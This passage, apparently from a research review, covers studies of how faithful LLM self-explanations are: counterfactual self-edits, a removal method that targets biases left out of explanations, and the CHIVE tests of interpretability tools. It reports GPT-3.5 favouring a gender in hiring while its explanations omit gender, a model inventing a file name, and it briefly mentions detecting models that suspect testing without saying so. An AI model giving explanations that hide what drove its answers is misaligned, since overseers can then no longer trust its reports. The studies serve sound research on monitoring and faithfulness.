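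Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, compared ten Llama and Qwen models of different sizes on film reviews and sentence pairs. In the basic method, they told the model which label the text had received, asked it for a minimal edit, and then had it classify the result. In a second version, the model wrote the edit in the same conversation as its original answer. In a third, it first listed the words responsible for the label and then changed only some of them. The table shows how often the label flipped.

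| Model and task | Basic | Same conversation | Words listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, film reviews | 3.0% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Llama 70B, film reviews | 82.4% | 96.0% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 72B, film reviews | 94.0% | 84.9% | 82.9% |
| Llama 1B, sentence pairs | 22.4% | 26.1% | 10.8% |
| Llama 70B, sentence pairs | 87.2% | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| Qwen 72B, sentence pairs | 93.7% | 95.2% | 92.0% |

Kalyvas and colleagues found that each doubling of a model's size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the flip rate. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results mostly agree, since the larger model in a family had the higher rate in 12 of 18 comparisons when the conversation was hidden, although they write that smaller models tend to do better. The models in both studies date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

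Listing the words first made the edits overlap more with the words people had marked as evidence, but it lowered the flip rate on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models. Asking a model for its reasons can therefore make an edit look more sensible without making it more accurate.

A high flip rate may reflect general patterns in the task rather than a model's ability to identify what its own answer depends on. If a model changes "dull" to "engaging" in a film review, almost any competent classifier will change its label. One could test for this by checking whether each model's edits flip other models' labels just as often. A low rate is also ambiguous, because a very small model may give the same label to nearly every text.

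Models find it harder to make an edit that is no larger than necessary. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) finds that when models are not asked to keep edits small, their edits easily change the answer but are too large to be informative, while small edits are less likely to change it. The models did not spontaneously predict how they would respond to their own edits, and instructing them to do so did not significantly improve the results.

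### Removing what an explanation leaves out

Models more often explain their answers in ordinary prose, which may omit something that influenced the answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from earlier work in which GPT-3.5 chose between a woman and a man for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of runs. When the candidates' genders were swapped and their other details stayed the same, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations never gave gender as a reason.

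Luo and colleagues turn the keep test into a remedy. A second model deletes the facts in the question that the first model's explanation does not give as reasons for its answer. The first model then answers the shortened question without seeing its earlier response. If gender was not among the stated reasons, it can no longer affect the answer, provided that the second model has removed every trace of it.

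They tried this on multiple-choice questions to which they had added a hint in favor of one option. For each part of the question, they measured how much changing it affected the model's answer and how often the model's explanation gave it as a reason. The method raised the correlation between the two from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. Telling the models to ignore the hint raised it only to 0.48 and 0.57, respectively. These results come from about 100 questions per model, chosen because the hint had changed the answer, so they show how well the method corrects known failures, not how common such failures are.

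The new explanation fits the new answer better but does not explain the old one. If the two answers differ, at least one omitted fact probably mattered. When the output is sampled, the investigator has to run both versions several times to be sure.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Another way to judge an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do after an edit. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows program, apply this standard to unexpected behavior in ordinary conversations. Their system, CHIVE, has four stages:

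1. It runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior.
3. An agent based on the same model edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, runs each version 30 times, and records how often the behavior occurs.
4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

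In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a short program that defined a function with two inputs called "max" and "min". It misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only one of 30. It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. In another case, a model had invented a file name. When the agent deleted an instruction to reply with "NO other text", without replacing it, the model pointed out that the file was missing.

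Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits and don't assume the agent's explanations are correct, because many probably miss something. They turn these effects into claims that a particular edit changes how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard the cases in between. With 30 runs per version, chance alone will hardly ever produce a change of 50 points, so these labels are much more reliable than ones based on ten runs and a single threshold.

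They then tested whether interpretability tools help to predict which claims are true. The tools translate a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text, into something readable:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features with short labels.

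Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true, either from the text alone or with up to five uses of one tool. Its estimates for the 1,294 Gemma claims were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Across all the settings tried, the tools changed AUROC by between -0.012 and +0.004, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. The tools also made no detectable difference with Qwen3-8B in place of Gemma, or with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Claude.

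The tools influenced individual predictions, but the cases where they helped were offset by others where they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Their output usually mentioned both the behavior and the part of the prompt that the edit targeted, which were already visible in the conversation, but it rarely connected the two. For true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

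Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict the effects of edits on their own behavior. Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B improved substantially, even on questions with planted hints, which the training had not included. On new claims, they did about as well as Opus did from reading the conversation. The models apparently did not rely on special access to their own workings, because when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned from data about each other, each predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own.

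The negative result covers only three tools, all of which read activations, so methods that examine a model's parameters might do better. The predictor was not allowed to alter the prompt or the activations, since that would have meant running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool could do under this rule, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

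The tests also cover only behavior that a prompt edit can explain, and anyone able to run the model could make that edit themselves. Anthropic mainly uses such tools where no clean edit is available, for example to find out whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. In a blog post on the study, Karvonen and colleagues say that the behavior in those cases tends to be more sophisticated and might therefore be easier to detect in the activations. They still consider the tools valuable as evidence about internal states, but advise treating causal claims based on their output as only suggestive until an experiment confirms them.
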